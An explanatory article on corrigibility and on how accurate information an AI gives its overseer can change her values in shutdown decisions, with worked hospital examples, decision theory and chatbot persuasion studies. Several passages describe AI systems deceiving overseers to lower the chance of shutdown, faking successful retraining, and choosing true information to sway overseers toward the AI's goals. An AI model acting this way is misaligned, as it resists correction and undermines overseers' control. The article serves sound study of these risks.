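# Information that changes an AI overseer's values during correction decisions

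## What is the problem when a fact changes the overseer's values?

Companies, hospitals and governments that run AI systems sometimes need to change, retrain or switch off a system. The person or body entitled to do this is the system's *overseer*, and the choice to change the system, stop it or leave it running is a *correction decision*. Much of the information an overseer uses comes from the AI system itself or from instruments that record what happens inside it. Most information changes only the overseer's beliefs. For example, a test result makes a fault seem more or less likely. Some information also changes what the overseer cares about. An official who watches footage of an accident, or reads a detailed record of something resembling distress inside a machine, may come away with different priorities but the same opinion of how well the machine works.

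A fact that changes an overseer's values creates a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to influence their overseers only in legitimate ways. One attractive proposal counts an influence as legitimate if the overseer, knowing everything relevant, would endorse the resulting decision. But an overseer whose values have changed may endorse one decision by her old values and a different one by her new values.

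### Corrigibility

Developers rarely get an AI system's goals exactly right at the first attempt. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* that training probably leaves a system with a scattered collection of goals that roughly match what the trainers wanted, reliable in the situations that training covered and unreliable elsewhere. Developers can look for the bad goals and train them away, but this fails if the system hides them or pretends that the retraining worked. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that developers may need to correct a system even when no one made a mistake, because their own preferences may change after they release it. The system may have caused that change by working as intended, for instance by helping moral philosophers make progress.

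*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction without deceiving or manipulating those who correct it. The definition goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set four requirements:

1. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
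3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least notify the programmers.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it creates subsystems or modifies itself.

Researchers have since tried to turn these requirements into algorithms, but Carey and Everitt wrote in *Human Control* (2023) that they knew of none that satisfied all four.

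The ban on manipulation exists because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to break it. Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to acting honestly if nobody presses its shutdown button, 90 to a plan that includes deception if nobody presses it, and 0 to being off. If it is honest, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If it deceives them, the probability falls to 0.3. Honesty is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the system and deception 0.7 × 90 = 63, so it deceives. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that a system that values shutdown too little gains by making shutdown less likely. A system that values shutdown too much gains by causing it, perhaps by alarming its programmers into pressing the button. A penalty for deception doesn't remove the problem, since the system still gains by finding a way to sway the programmers that the definition of "deception"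 doesn't cover.

Much therefore depends on what counts as manipulation, which the 2015 paper leaves open. It does warn against treating every action that lowers the chance of shutdown as manipulation. Such an action may be innocent, as when a system takes extra care to make a new subsystem corrigible and the programmers, seeing this, grow more confident in the system.

### The informed-verdict test

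Few people want an AI system that has no influence on its overseer's opinions, though forbidding all influence would be simple. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word broadly, for AI that keeps him informed about its behavior, helps him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and leaves him in control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses both this sense and a narrower one, and suggests training AI systems to volunteer whatever they expect their users or developers would want to know. A system that is corrigible in the broad sense has to teach, so its designers need a way to tell teaching from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes that distinction as contentious in practice. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead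 people to beliefs they authentically endorse.

Under the *informed-verdict test*, an influence on an overseer is legitimate if the overseer would endorse the resulting decision when fully informed. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers a version in which the judge is an idealized copy of the person, with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. In this version, an AI gives counsel if it moves the person towards that copy's conclusions and manipulates if it moves them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, with some reservations, but has no idea how to train an AI to want it. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies a related idea to the influence itself. It defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people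 have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. It also says that Claude should treat it as a red flag for manipulation if it expects someone to be upset on learning how it tried to influence them.

The appeal of the test is easiest to see in a numerical example. A hospital's logistics system schedules beds, orders drugs and sends blood to the wards, and its overseer may shut it down or leave it running. Her *credence* in something is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1, and her *utility* for an outcome is a number for how much she values it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. For example, a fair coin toss with a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has an expected utility of 5.

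For this overseer, shutting the system down has utility 0. Leaving it running has utility +10 if the system is sound and −30 if it is defective. Her credence in a defect is 0.3, so the expected utility of leaving it running is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = 7 − 9 = −2.

That is less than 0, so she shuts the system down. With these utilities, she would leave it running only if her credence in a defect were below 0.25.

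Now suppose the system forges an inspection report, which lowers her credence in a defect to 0.1. The expected utility of leaving it running rises to 9 − 3 = 6, and she leaves it on. Had she known about the forgery, her credence would have stayed at 0.3 and she would have shut the system down, so the report fails the test. If real inspectors had examined the system and given her good grounds for a credence of 0.1, she would have made the same choice knowing all the facts, and their report would have passed.

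Some influence that contains no falsehood also fails the test. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an aging billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his estate among his grandnephews. He has no time to look at every picture, so the valet can sway his decision by putting flattering photos of one grandnephew on top. Every photo is genuine, so a rule against lying would not by itself prohibit this, yet the billionaire might have decided otherwise if he had seen them all.

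### The file

In the earlier example, the overseer's credence in a defect is 0.3 and she is about to shut the system down. She asks the system for anything else she would want to know, and it sends her a file on its own inner states, which engineers check and find accurate and complete. She already knew in outline that the system has states that work somewhat like distress when someone halts it, and she had given them no weight. The file describes these states in detail. It contains nothing about faults, so her credence in a defect stays at 0.3, and leaving the system running still has an expected utility of −2. But after reading the file, she minds putting the system through those states for its own sake, so shutting it down now has a utility of −5 for her, and she leaves it running.

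The overseer's change in values may be reasonable. Anthropic describes the moral status of its own models as deeply uncertain and considers the question serious enough to warrant caution. A thoughtful person could assign shutdown a utility of 0 or −5.

The file changed one of the overseer's *basic values*, the things a person cares about for their own sake and not as a means or because of a factual belief. Information that changes a person's basic values or their relative weight, and not only their credences, is *transformative information*. The example stipulates that the file is transformative. Showing this for a real overseer would take some work, because a reader who ends up caring more has often learned new facts too.

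In this story nobody lied, the system left nothing out and didn't put a flattering photo on top of the pile, and the overseer's estimate of the risk is as good as it was before. But as Byrnes remarks, even true information can change what a person wants. Armstrong's second version of the billionaire story is closer to the hospital case than the version with the photo albums. The billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet can focus on administrative costs, on animals or on the needs of the man's own community. Each lesson fits the billionaire's vague ideas about charity, but each would leave him with different values.

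The informed-verdict test is whether the overseer, fully informed, would endorse leaving the system on. By the utilities she had before reading the file, she would not, because shutdown is worth 0, running is worth −2, and no fact in the file changes those numbers. This is the *earlier verdict*. By the utilities she has after reading it, she would, because running is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −5. This is the *later verdict*. In the forgery case, more information settled the question by returning her credence to 0.3. Here both verdicts already rest on the same complete set of facts, so more information can't make them agree. On the earlier values, shutdown is the better choice if her credence in a defect exceeds 0.25. On the later values, the threshold is 0.375, and her credence lies between the two.

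A test that always sided with the overseer's later verdict, on the grounds that she is fully informed only after reading the file, would approve any true information that persuaded her. A system that could predict its overseer well could search the accurate files it might send for the one most likely to make her share its goals, and whatever she then decided would count as endorsed. A test that always sided with her earlier verdict would condemn an influence merely because she came to see something as important, even if she is glad of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that when values themselves change, and do not merely catch up with new facts or better reasoning, there is no sense in which the new preferences are more informed than the old. Philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed face a similar difficulty.

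The problem came up in the discussion under Armstrong's post. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, asked whether an AI should be corrigible to the original user, with the beliefs and values that person started with, or to the current one. Dai added that the current user's values can change, and that the AI itself can influence them. Christiano acknowledged this but still chose the current user, saying the AI should aim to influence the user's values in the way the user wants. Dai replied that even small errors in the AI's understanding of what the user wants here could grow into a large drift in values, and that users may have little idea of how they want their values to change. In research on learning from human feedback, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the similar question of which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral judgments shift over time. It separates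 legitimate shifts, which training should respect, from those it might ignore. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. Whether the file counts as permissible change or manipulation depends on who is judging.

### A push towards shutdown

The file led the overseer to keep the system running, but true information can also lead her to shut it down. Suppose the hospital and the original utilities are the same, but her credence in a defect is 0.2. Leaving the system running has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = +2, so she leaves it on. She knows that the system once sent blood to the wrong ward and that a patient died, and her credence of 0.2 already takes the incident into account. Then a nurse who was there gives her a true, minute-by-minute account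 of that night. She learns nothing new about how often the system fails, but she now gives more weight to deaths of this kind, and the utility of running a defective system falls from −30 to −50. The expected utility of leaving it on is now 8 − 10 = −2, so she shuts it down.

| | Credence in a defect | Utility of shutdown | Running, if sound | Running, if defective | Running, expected | Decision |
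|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the file | 0.3 | 0 | +10 | −30 | −2 | Shut down |
| After the file | 0.3 | −5 | +10 | −30 | −2 | Leave running |
| Before the nurse's account | 0.2 | 0 | +10 | −30 | +2 | Leave running |
| After the nurse's account | 0.2 | 0 | +10 | −50 | −2 | Shut down |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists, among manipulative tactics, inducing an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it really is. Whether the nurse manipulated the overseer in this way depends on how appropriate shutdown really is, and the overseer's two sets of values differ on that. If −30 was the right weight, the nurse's account inflated it. But the overseer may have written down −30 without grasping what a death on the ward is like, in which case the account corrected it. Anthropic permits Claude to appeal to emotion where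 the appeal is accurate and relevant, and the nurse's account seems to be both.

A cautious designer might propose that the overseer shut the system down whenever the two verdicts conflict. This rule would follow the earlier verdict in the file case and the later verdict in the nurse case, so it doesn't settle which values deserve authority. It also treats shutdown as the safe default, but shutting down a system that a hospital depends on to get blood to its wards would harm people too.

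## How can a change of values be told from a change of beliefs?

An observer at the hospital would see the overseer prepare to shut down the logistics system, read the file on its inner states, and leave it running. By assumption, the file changed her values. But the observer would see the same thing if she had always cared about such states and had only learned something new about them from the file.

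On the *belief reading*, the overseer has always given a utility of −50 to shutting down a system that suffers when halted. Her credence that this system suffers was only 0.01, so the expected utility of shutting it down was 0.01 × (−50) = −0.5, which she rounded to 0. The file raised her credence to 0.1, so the expected utility is now 0.1 × (−50) = −5.

On the *value reading*, before she read the file, the overseer gave no weight to whatever went on inside the machine. After reading it, she cares, and her utility for shutdown falls from 0 to −5.

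Leaving the system running is worth −2 throughout, so on both readings she first prefers shutdown and then prefers to leave the system on. A careful observer might try to detect the missing 0.5. If her credence in a defect had been 0.26, running would have been worth −0.4, and she would have left the system on if shutdown was worth −0.5 to her and switched it off if shutdown was worth 0. But the observer would learn from this only that she gave the matter a little weight beforehand, not whether the weight came from a small credence in something terrible or from a mild dislike of something she was sure about.

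The result of the informed-verdict test depends on which reading is right. If the belief reading is right, the overseer has one set of utilities, and her earlier decision was ill-informed, as it was when the system forged an inspection report. Her only fully informed verdict is then to leave the system running. She has two informed verdicts only if the value reading is right.

### Why choices don't settle it

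The trouble is general. Each term in an expected utility is a credence in a *state of the world*, meaning one way the relevant facts might be, multiplied by a utility. Choices depend only on the products. Anyone who halves the credence in a state and doubles every utility in it leaves the products alone, and so predicts the same choices. (The credences must still add up to 1, which a common rescaling takes care of.)

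Here are two descriptions of the overseer after she has read the file:

| | Credence | Utility of shutdown | Utility of leaving it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description A: the system suffers | 0.1 | −50 | −2 |
| Description A: it does not | 0.9 | 0 | −2 |
| Description B: the system suffers | 0.5 | −10 | −0.4 |
| Description B: it does not | 0.5 | 0 | −3.6 |

Under both descriptions, shutdown has an expected utility of −5 and running −2. In description A, the overseer thinks there is a small chance of something dreadful, and in description B, an even chance of something fairly bad. If the same adjustment applies to every other outcome she might face, none of her choices between acts will show which description is correct.

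Description B looks contrived because leaving the system running is worth different amounts in the two states. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change*, Leonard Savage's decision theory, the version most economists use, excludes this by requiring a consequence to have the same utility in every state. With that requirement, a person's choices usually determine a single set of credences. But the requirement is an assumption about her that her choices don't establish. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the credences also depend on which goods one assumes to be constant in value. To adapt their example of two currencies, suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence in rain is 1/2. But if a dollar will buy 100 yen if it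 rains and 200 yen if it doesn't, and yen rather than dollars are worth the same to her either way, her credence in rain must be 2/3, because 2/3 × 100 = 1/3 × 200.

For the overseer, the assumption is doubtful in the very case where it is needed. A patient's death is presumably as bad whether or not the logistics system suffers, but she may well think it worse to run a hospital on a machine that suffers when halted than on one that doesn't.

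Economists who wanted credences without this assumption had to add another kind of evidence. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, required a person's actual preferences to be consistent with the preferences she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. She therefore also has to rank her options as if those were the real odds. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that because the hypothetical distribution is arbitrary, the method doesn't guarantee a unique credence. It defends a different set of axioms, which does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses two rankings: one of the acts the person can really choose, and one of lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize. In the hospital, such a pair might be "the system suffers,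 and we shut it down". If the two rankings agree within each state, they jointly fix her utilities and her credences. The exception is a state in which she is indifferent between all the prizes, because her preferences can't reveal how likely she thinks that state is.

### Asking the earlier self

The theoretical distinction also gives a practical test. Before the overseer opens the file, someone asks her, "Suppose engineers had established that the system suffers when you halt it. Would you still want it shut down?" If the file would change her beliefs, she says no, since shutdown would then be worth −50 and running −2. If it would change her values, she says yes, because that kind of suffering does not yet matter to her and shutdown is still worth 0.

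The questioner can get a number as well as a yes or no by asking what she would do if the chance that the system suffers were 1 in 100, then 2 in 100, then 5 in 100. On the belief reading, she changes her mind at a probability of 0.04, where 0.04 × (−50) equals the −2 of leaving the system on, so the questioner can work out the −50 from the point where she switches. Her own opinion about whether the system suffers doesn't affect her answers, because the questioner supplies the odds. On the value reading, she never changes her mind, even at a probability of 1.

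Strohmaier and Messerli's distinction between derived and fundamental preferences explains why this is the right question to ask. A *derived* preference is justified by a person's other preferences and beliefs. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one after learning that it has won, because she already wanted a winning ticket. A *fundamental* preference is one that no other preference or belief of hers justifies. Information can change fundamental preferences too. In their example, an outgoing person gets a letter about the death of someone close and loses all taste for company. The letter caused the change, but nothing she wanted before, combined with what the letter told her, gives her a reason to dislike parties. The conditional question tests whether the overseer has such a reason for her new choice. If her existing preferences and the new fact together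 justify that choice, she will say in advance that she would make it.

The question has to be about what the overseer *now* wants done if the fact is true, not what she will want after reading the file. An overseer who knows herself well might predict that the file will move her to pity and that she will keep the system on, even though she now wants it shut down regardless. Her prediction is useful, but it is about what she will want later, not what she wants now.

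The stated odds must also be the odds that the file supports. Suppose an overseer assigns a utility of −2 to leaving a system running and −10 to switching off a system that suffers. The file changes the −10 to −50 and raises her credence that the system suffers from 0.01 to 0.1. With only the new credence, shutdown would be worth −1, and with only the new utility it would be worth −0.5, so she would shut the system down in either case. Together, the two changes make shutdown worth −5, and she leaves the system running. If someone had asked her beforehand to suppose that the system certainly suffers, she would have compared −10 with −2 and chosen to leave it running, and the questioner would have wrongly concluded that her old values and the facts were enough to explain her decision. If asked to suppose a 0.1 chance of suffering, she would have chosen shutdown, and the questioner could have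 seen that her values had changed. I expect most real cases to be mixtures like this one, so a test that asks only about certainties will miss many changes of value.

An observer can use the test to identify what kind of change has occurred, or would occur, but not to predict who will undergo it. Strohmaier and Messerli describe two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both already knew that patients die and had a good sense of how it would feel, yet after they see a patient die, Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that preferences differ in robustness as well as strength, so it takes a more intense experience to change Paris's. The nurse's account of the night the blood went to the wrong ward is a similar case, because two overseers could give identical answers beforehand, hear the same account, and reach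 opposite decisions.

### Where the question breaks down

The conditional question works only if the overseer's earlier self understands it. The file might describe a state with no human counterpart, such as something resembling distress spread over a thousand copies of the system, none of which remembers the others. If asked whether she would mind such a state, she would understand very little of the question until someone explained it, and a good enough explanation would amount to giving her the file. L. A. Paul's term *epistemic transformation* covers the extreme case, in which only the experience itself could teach her what she needs to know.

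Decision theory offers little help in telling a change of values from a change of beliefs. The philosopher Richard Bradley, as summarised by Strohmaier and Messerli, distinguishes the possibilities that exist from those a person is aware of. When she becomes aware of new ones, a rational person keeps her old attitudes, now conditional on the old possibilities. An overseer can use this rule to keep ranking the outcomes she had already considered, but it doesn't determine the utility of an outcome she has just thought of. The utility she gives that outcome neither reveals a value she already held nor replaces one.

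She may also have understood the question and never made up her mind. "She gave it no weight" could mean that she considered the matter and dismissed it, or that it never came up. Bradley models an unsettled person as a group of *avatars*, imaginary versions of her who agree on everything she has settled and disagree on the rest. One avatar of the overseer values shutdown at 0 and another at −5, and reading the file eliminates the first. Her later verdict then doesn't contradict an earlier one, because she hadn't settled on one. A questioner can sometimes spot this, because an unsettled person tends to hesitate or give different answers on different days. But people also invent firm answers on the spot, so a firm answer about a situation she has never thought about is weak evidence of what she valued.

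The only reliable evidence of how the overseer would have answered before she received the information is a record made at the time. If nobody made one, she can still be asked afterwards: "Suppose it turned out that the system almost certainly doesn't suffer. Would you shut it down after all?" A yes shows that her concern now depends on a belief about suffering. It doesn't show that she had the concern before, since the −50 may be as new as the credence of 0.1. Her current values also affect how she remembers what she used to care about.

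### What being told is worth

An overseer's response to free information can also separate a change of values from a change of beliefs. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

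Schwarz gives the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one act for every possible finding, so the best she can get is the highest average result of any single act. With the evidence, she can pick the best act for each finding. The average of those best results is at least as high as the average for any single act, so looking first never does worse in expectation.

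Suppose the overseer in the hospital can have the system inspected, freely and infallibly, when her credence in a defect is 0.3. Without the inspection, she shuts the system down and gets 0. With it, she leaves the system on if it is sound (+10, with probability 0.7) and shuts it down if it is defective (0, with probability 0.3). The expected result is 7, so the inspection is worth 7 to her before she knows what it will find.

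On the belief reading, the same holds for the file on the system's inner states. Suppose she thinks the file has a 0.1 chance of raising her credence in suffering to 0.1, and will otherwise lower that credence to 0. Her expected credence after reading it is then 0.01, which matches her present credence, as it should. Without the file, she shuts the system down, with an expected value of −0.5. If she reads it, she leaves the system running in the first case, for −2, and shuts it down in the second, for 0, so the average is −0.2. The file is therefore worth +0.3, and she has good reason to open it.

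If being told changes her values, the theorem fails. She shuts the system down if nobody tells her and leaves it running if somebody does. By her earlier values, shutdown is worth 0 and running is worth −2, so being told is worth −2. By her later values, shutdown is worth −5 and running is worth −2, so being told is worth +3. The earlier overseer would give up as much as 2 units of utility to keep a free, accurate and complete file closed, and the later one is glad she opened it. In the nurse's case, being told leads the overseer to shut down a system that would otherwise have stayed on. Shutdown is worth 0, and running is worth +2 by the earlier values and −2 by the later ones, so hearing the nurse is worth −2 by the earlier values and +2 by the later ones.

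Schwarz's reconstruction of Good's proof explicitly assumes that the person updates her credences correctly, then chooses whatever maximises expected utility, and keeps the same basic desires. She can then leave the decision to her future self, who wants the same things and knows more. The last assumption fails for an overseer whose values will change, because she would be leaving the decision to someone with different aims.

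The theorem can fail for reasons other than a change of values, and some of them are harmless. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and someone offers to tell you who the villain is. You sensibly refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel. Your tastes never change, and you would see being told as a loss both before and after. When information changes an overseer's values, by contrast, the earlier and the later overseer disagree about whether telling her was a loss.

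The loss also depends on how close the decision was. If the file had also contained the infallible inspection, the overseer's values would still have changed, but she would have left a sound system on and shut a defective one down under either set of values. Running a defective system is worth −30 to her, and shutting it down is worth −5 even under her new values. The two sets of values lead to different decisions only when her credence in a defect is between their thresholds of 0.25 and 0.375, and strong evidence about faults, in either direction, moves it out of that range.

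An overseer who turns down a free file that wouldn't spoil anything may be protecting her present values, since her refusal is hard to explain if the file would change only her beliefs. An observer learns little if she opens it, though, because many people don't foresee that a file will change what they care about and will open it either way.

### Can a fact alone change a basic value?

Some economists would deny that the overseer's values had changed, whatever she said. In a 1977 paper that Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that basic tastes are stable and the same for everyone. They attributed apparent changes of taste to changes in information, prices or circumstances. On their account, fashions change because people have always wanted social distinction and different clothes now provide it. Likewise, one could say that the overseer always wanted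 to be at peace with her decisions, and that she learned from the file which decision would allow this.

A change in someone's choices can always be explained without a change of tastes, but Bradley replies that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, grant that the fixed-taste model is elegant and parsimonious, but argue that it can't account for changes that come from experience and not from learning. The conditional question shows how the extra assumptions can accumulate. If the overseer said beforehand that she would shut the system down even if it suffered, but then changes her mind, a defender of fixed tastes has to find some further fact that the question left out, and then another if she gives the same answer about that one.

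Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to Bradley, the economist Ken Binmore calls a preference intrinsic only if nothing a person could learn would change it. By that definition, transformative information is impossible, but hardly anyone has an intrinsic preference. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference or belief justifies it, which allows a fundamental preference to change when the person learns something.

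The deeper dispute is whether the file could give the overseer a *reason* for her new values or could only cause them. On a view that philosophers trace to David Hume, only beliefs represent how the world is, and only desires move people to act. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* summarizes the resulting theory of motivation as the claim that anyone who acts intentionally must already have had a desire to do so. On this theory, a fact about the machine's inner states can show the overseer how to get what she already wants. If it gives her a new basic value, it merely causes that value, as the letter caused its reader's distaste for company, and the truth of the file doesn't support the new value. Opponents reply that some beliefs, above all moral ones, can move a person by themselves. On their view, someone who comes to believe that halting the system wrongs it can be moved not to halt it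 without a separate desire to avoid wronging machines.

David Lewis tried to refute a precise version of this reply. The *desire-as-belief* thesis is that how much a person desires something to be so equals her credence that it would be good. Lewis combined this with a principle of *invariance*, which says that learning that something is so doesn't change how much one desires it. As Bradley and List (2009) restate the argument in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, the two claims together imply that a person's credence that a thing is good must stay the same when she learns that it is so. The proposition that it is so and the proposition that it is good must therefore be probabilistically independent, but ordinary learning can make them dependent.

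For example, suppose the overseer's credence that the system will stay on is 0.5, her credence that its staying on is good is 0.6, and the two are independent. She then learns that the two claims are not both true. Her credence that its staying on is good falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and by the desire-as-belief thesis, so does her desire for it to stay on. But if she then learned that the system will stay on, her credence that this is good would drop to 0, and so would her desire. Invariance fails, so Lewis rejected the thesis.

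Bradley and List prefer to keep the desire-as-belief thesis and re-examine invariance. They separate factual propositions, such as "the system enters this state when halted", from evaluative ones, such as "states of this kind matter". If a person treats the two kinds as independent, desire-as-belief and invariance are consistent, and remain so whatever facts she learns. If she treats them as connected, there is little reason to expect her desires to stay the same when she learns a fact.

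In the hospital case, an overseer for whom facts and values are independent can't rationally update her values on a factual file, however long it is. If the file changes her values anyway, it does so by some means other than rational updating. An overseer who already thought that states with a certain structure would probably matter can revise her view of what is good by ordinary learning, and she would have said so in advance if asked. If some desires are beliefs about the good, more cases count as changes of belief, but we can still use the conditional question to distinguish changes that her earlier outlook supports from those it doesn't.

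According to the philosopher Douglas Ian Campbell, Lewis's critics generally accept his argument as sound but try to show that its implications are less severe than they seem. Campbell thinks the argument is unsound because one of its essential assumptions is false by principles Lewis accepted. *Desire Expectation Invariance* also attacks the argument directly, rejecting invariance as implausible and inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis assumed. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that Hume's opponents can avoid Lewis's conclusion by using causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a formula that both camps can accept, on which a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected* goodness. The overseer's −5 may then be an average over her uncertainty about how bad it is to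 halt such a system, which is another way a change of belief can look like a change of value.

Hájek and Pettit (2004) argue in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis's result, and further negative results by others, don't apply if what is good depends partly on the agent's own mental state. "Shutting it down is good" might then be true when the overseer says it before reading the file and false when she says it afterwards, much as "I am hungry" can be true before lunch and false after it. Neither verdict would be a mistake, and no further fact about the machine would show otherwise.

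Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, avoid the argument about belief and desire by modelling attention. In their model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of her options are *motivationally salient* to her and on a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, called a weighing relation. Someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Her preferences change because different properties have become salient to her, while her weighing relation stays the same.

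In this model, leaving the system on has the property of exposing patients to risk, and shutting it down has the property of putting the system through something like distress. Suppose the overseer ranks having neither property above risk, and risk above distress. While only the risk is salient to her, she prefers shutdown because it has no salient drawback. Once the distress is salient too, shutdown has the worse drawback, so she leaves the system on, even though her weighing relation has not changed.

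This is a problem for the conditional question, because mentioning distress may be enough to make it salient. The earlier self would then answer as the later self does, and an observer would conclude that the file had only informed her. Whether this happens depends on what salience is, which Dietrich and List leave open. If it is attention or simple awareness, the question has the same effect as the file. If it takes emotion or a qualitative understanding of the state, the file will move the earlier overseer but the question won't. Strohmaier and Messerli add that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference. If it never changes, the theory describes people whose deepest preferences are fixed, and it can't account for someone who comes to weigh the same properties differently. The nurse's account seems to have had this effect, since the overseer was already considering patients' deaths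 and came to give them more weight.

The later overseer might reject all of these descriptions. She may say that halting the system was bad all along, and that the file let her see it. On this view her earlier 0 was an error, like a colour-blind person's report that two ties match, and her answer to the conditional question would show what she valued but not what was worth valuing. That could be true, but she would describe the experience in the same words if the file had merely stirred up her sympathies. Suppose two overseers of the same hospital both start with the original values and a credence of 0.3 that the system is defective. One reads the file and leaves the system on. The other hears the nurse's account and becomes more determined to shut it down. Both sources are accurate, and both overseers report having finally seen what was at stake.

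## Does information change what people value, and for how long?

The hospital example assumes that a file or a nurse's account can change what an overseer cares about. To test whether accurate information does this to real people, researchers have mainly used conversations with chatbots and vivid evidence such as photographs of wounds. None of these studies put participants in charge of an AI system, so their results apply to overseers only by analogy. Experiments on switching off machines are closer to the overseer's situation.

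### Two experiments with chatbots

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight moderately immoral events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each event was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the event again. For four of the events, the researchers had prompted the chatbot to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for a stricter view if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four events, it chatted about something unrelated. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated the events a third time.

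| Average immorality rating (1 to 9) | Before the chat | Right after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat on an unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chats moved ratings in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and the ratings had not moved back two weeks later. The shift towards strictness was about one and a half points on a nine-point scale. Its effect size, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary), was 1.58 right after the chat and above 2 at the follow-up. By convention, 0.8 is large. The ratings moved slightly further during the two weeks, but by no more than chance would explain. An index combining both directions of persuasion was still higher at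 two weeks for the persuasive chats than for the unrelated ones, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, after the researchers had removed two outliers).

The design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something again. The unrelated chats don't fully correct for this, because their average mixes events that participants had rated high with events they had rated low, and the two drifts cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But thinking about an awkward situation for five minutes might also moderate people's views of it, whoever they talk to, and no participant discussed an event with a neutral partner.

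Teng and colleagues describe the result as a change in core moral values, but they measured something narrower. A participant who goes easier on the manager may have changed her values and now care less about fairness. She may instead have started thinking about family loyalty, which she valued all along. Or she may now picture a relative who was ill and not lazy, and so hold a different belief about the case. Her rating would be the same whichever was true. Asking participants about new cases of favouritism would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but they rated the same eight events throughout. Their opinions on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently than their ratings, and on the combined index the effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks.

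Many participants may not have had a firm view before the chats. In a pilot study, 42 other people rated their confidence in their judgments of these events, and average confidence ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. The chats may therefore have helped people form a view more often than they changed a firm one. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot.

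Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured people's priorities more directly and found an effect that faded within minutes. They gave 200 US adults three dilemmas, one after another, adapted from real requests for advice on Reddit. Each set a person's own interests against obligations to others. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner likes living. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants read 19 short portraits of people and rated how much each resembled them, from 1 to 6. The study defined *personal focus* as the average rating for independence and personal success minus the average for tradition, security and care for others.

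Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the models to help people reason without recommending an action or advocating any value. People who talked with a model still moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal focus than those who read the summary (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51). All three models moved them in the same direction. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for ambition and success, while raw ratings for concern about others barely fell.

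Everyone then spent about six minutes on the third dilemma without AI. By the end, the gap between talkers and readers had almost disappeared. The talkers had lost only about half of their earlier rise. The rest of the narrowing came from the readers' scores, which had drifted upwards throughout the session.

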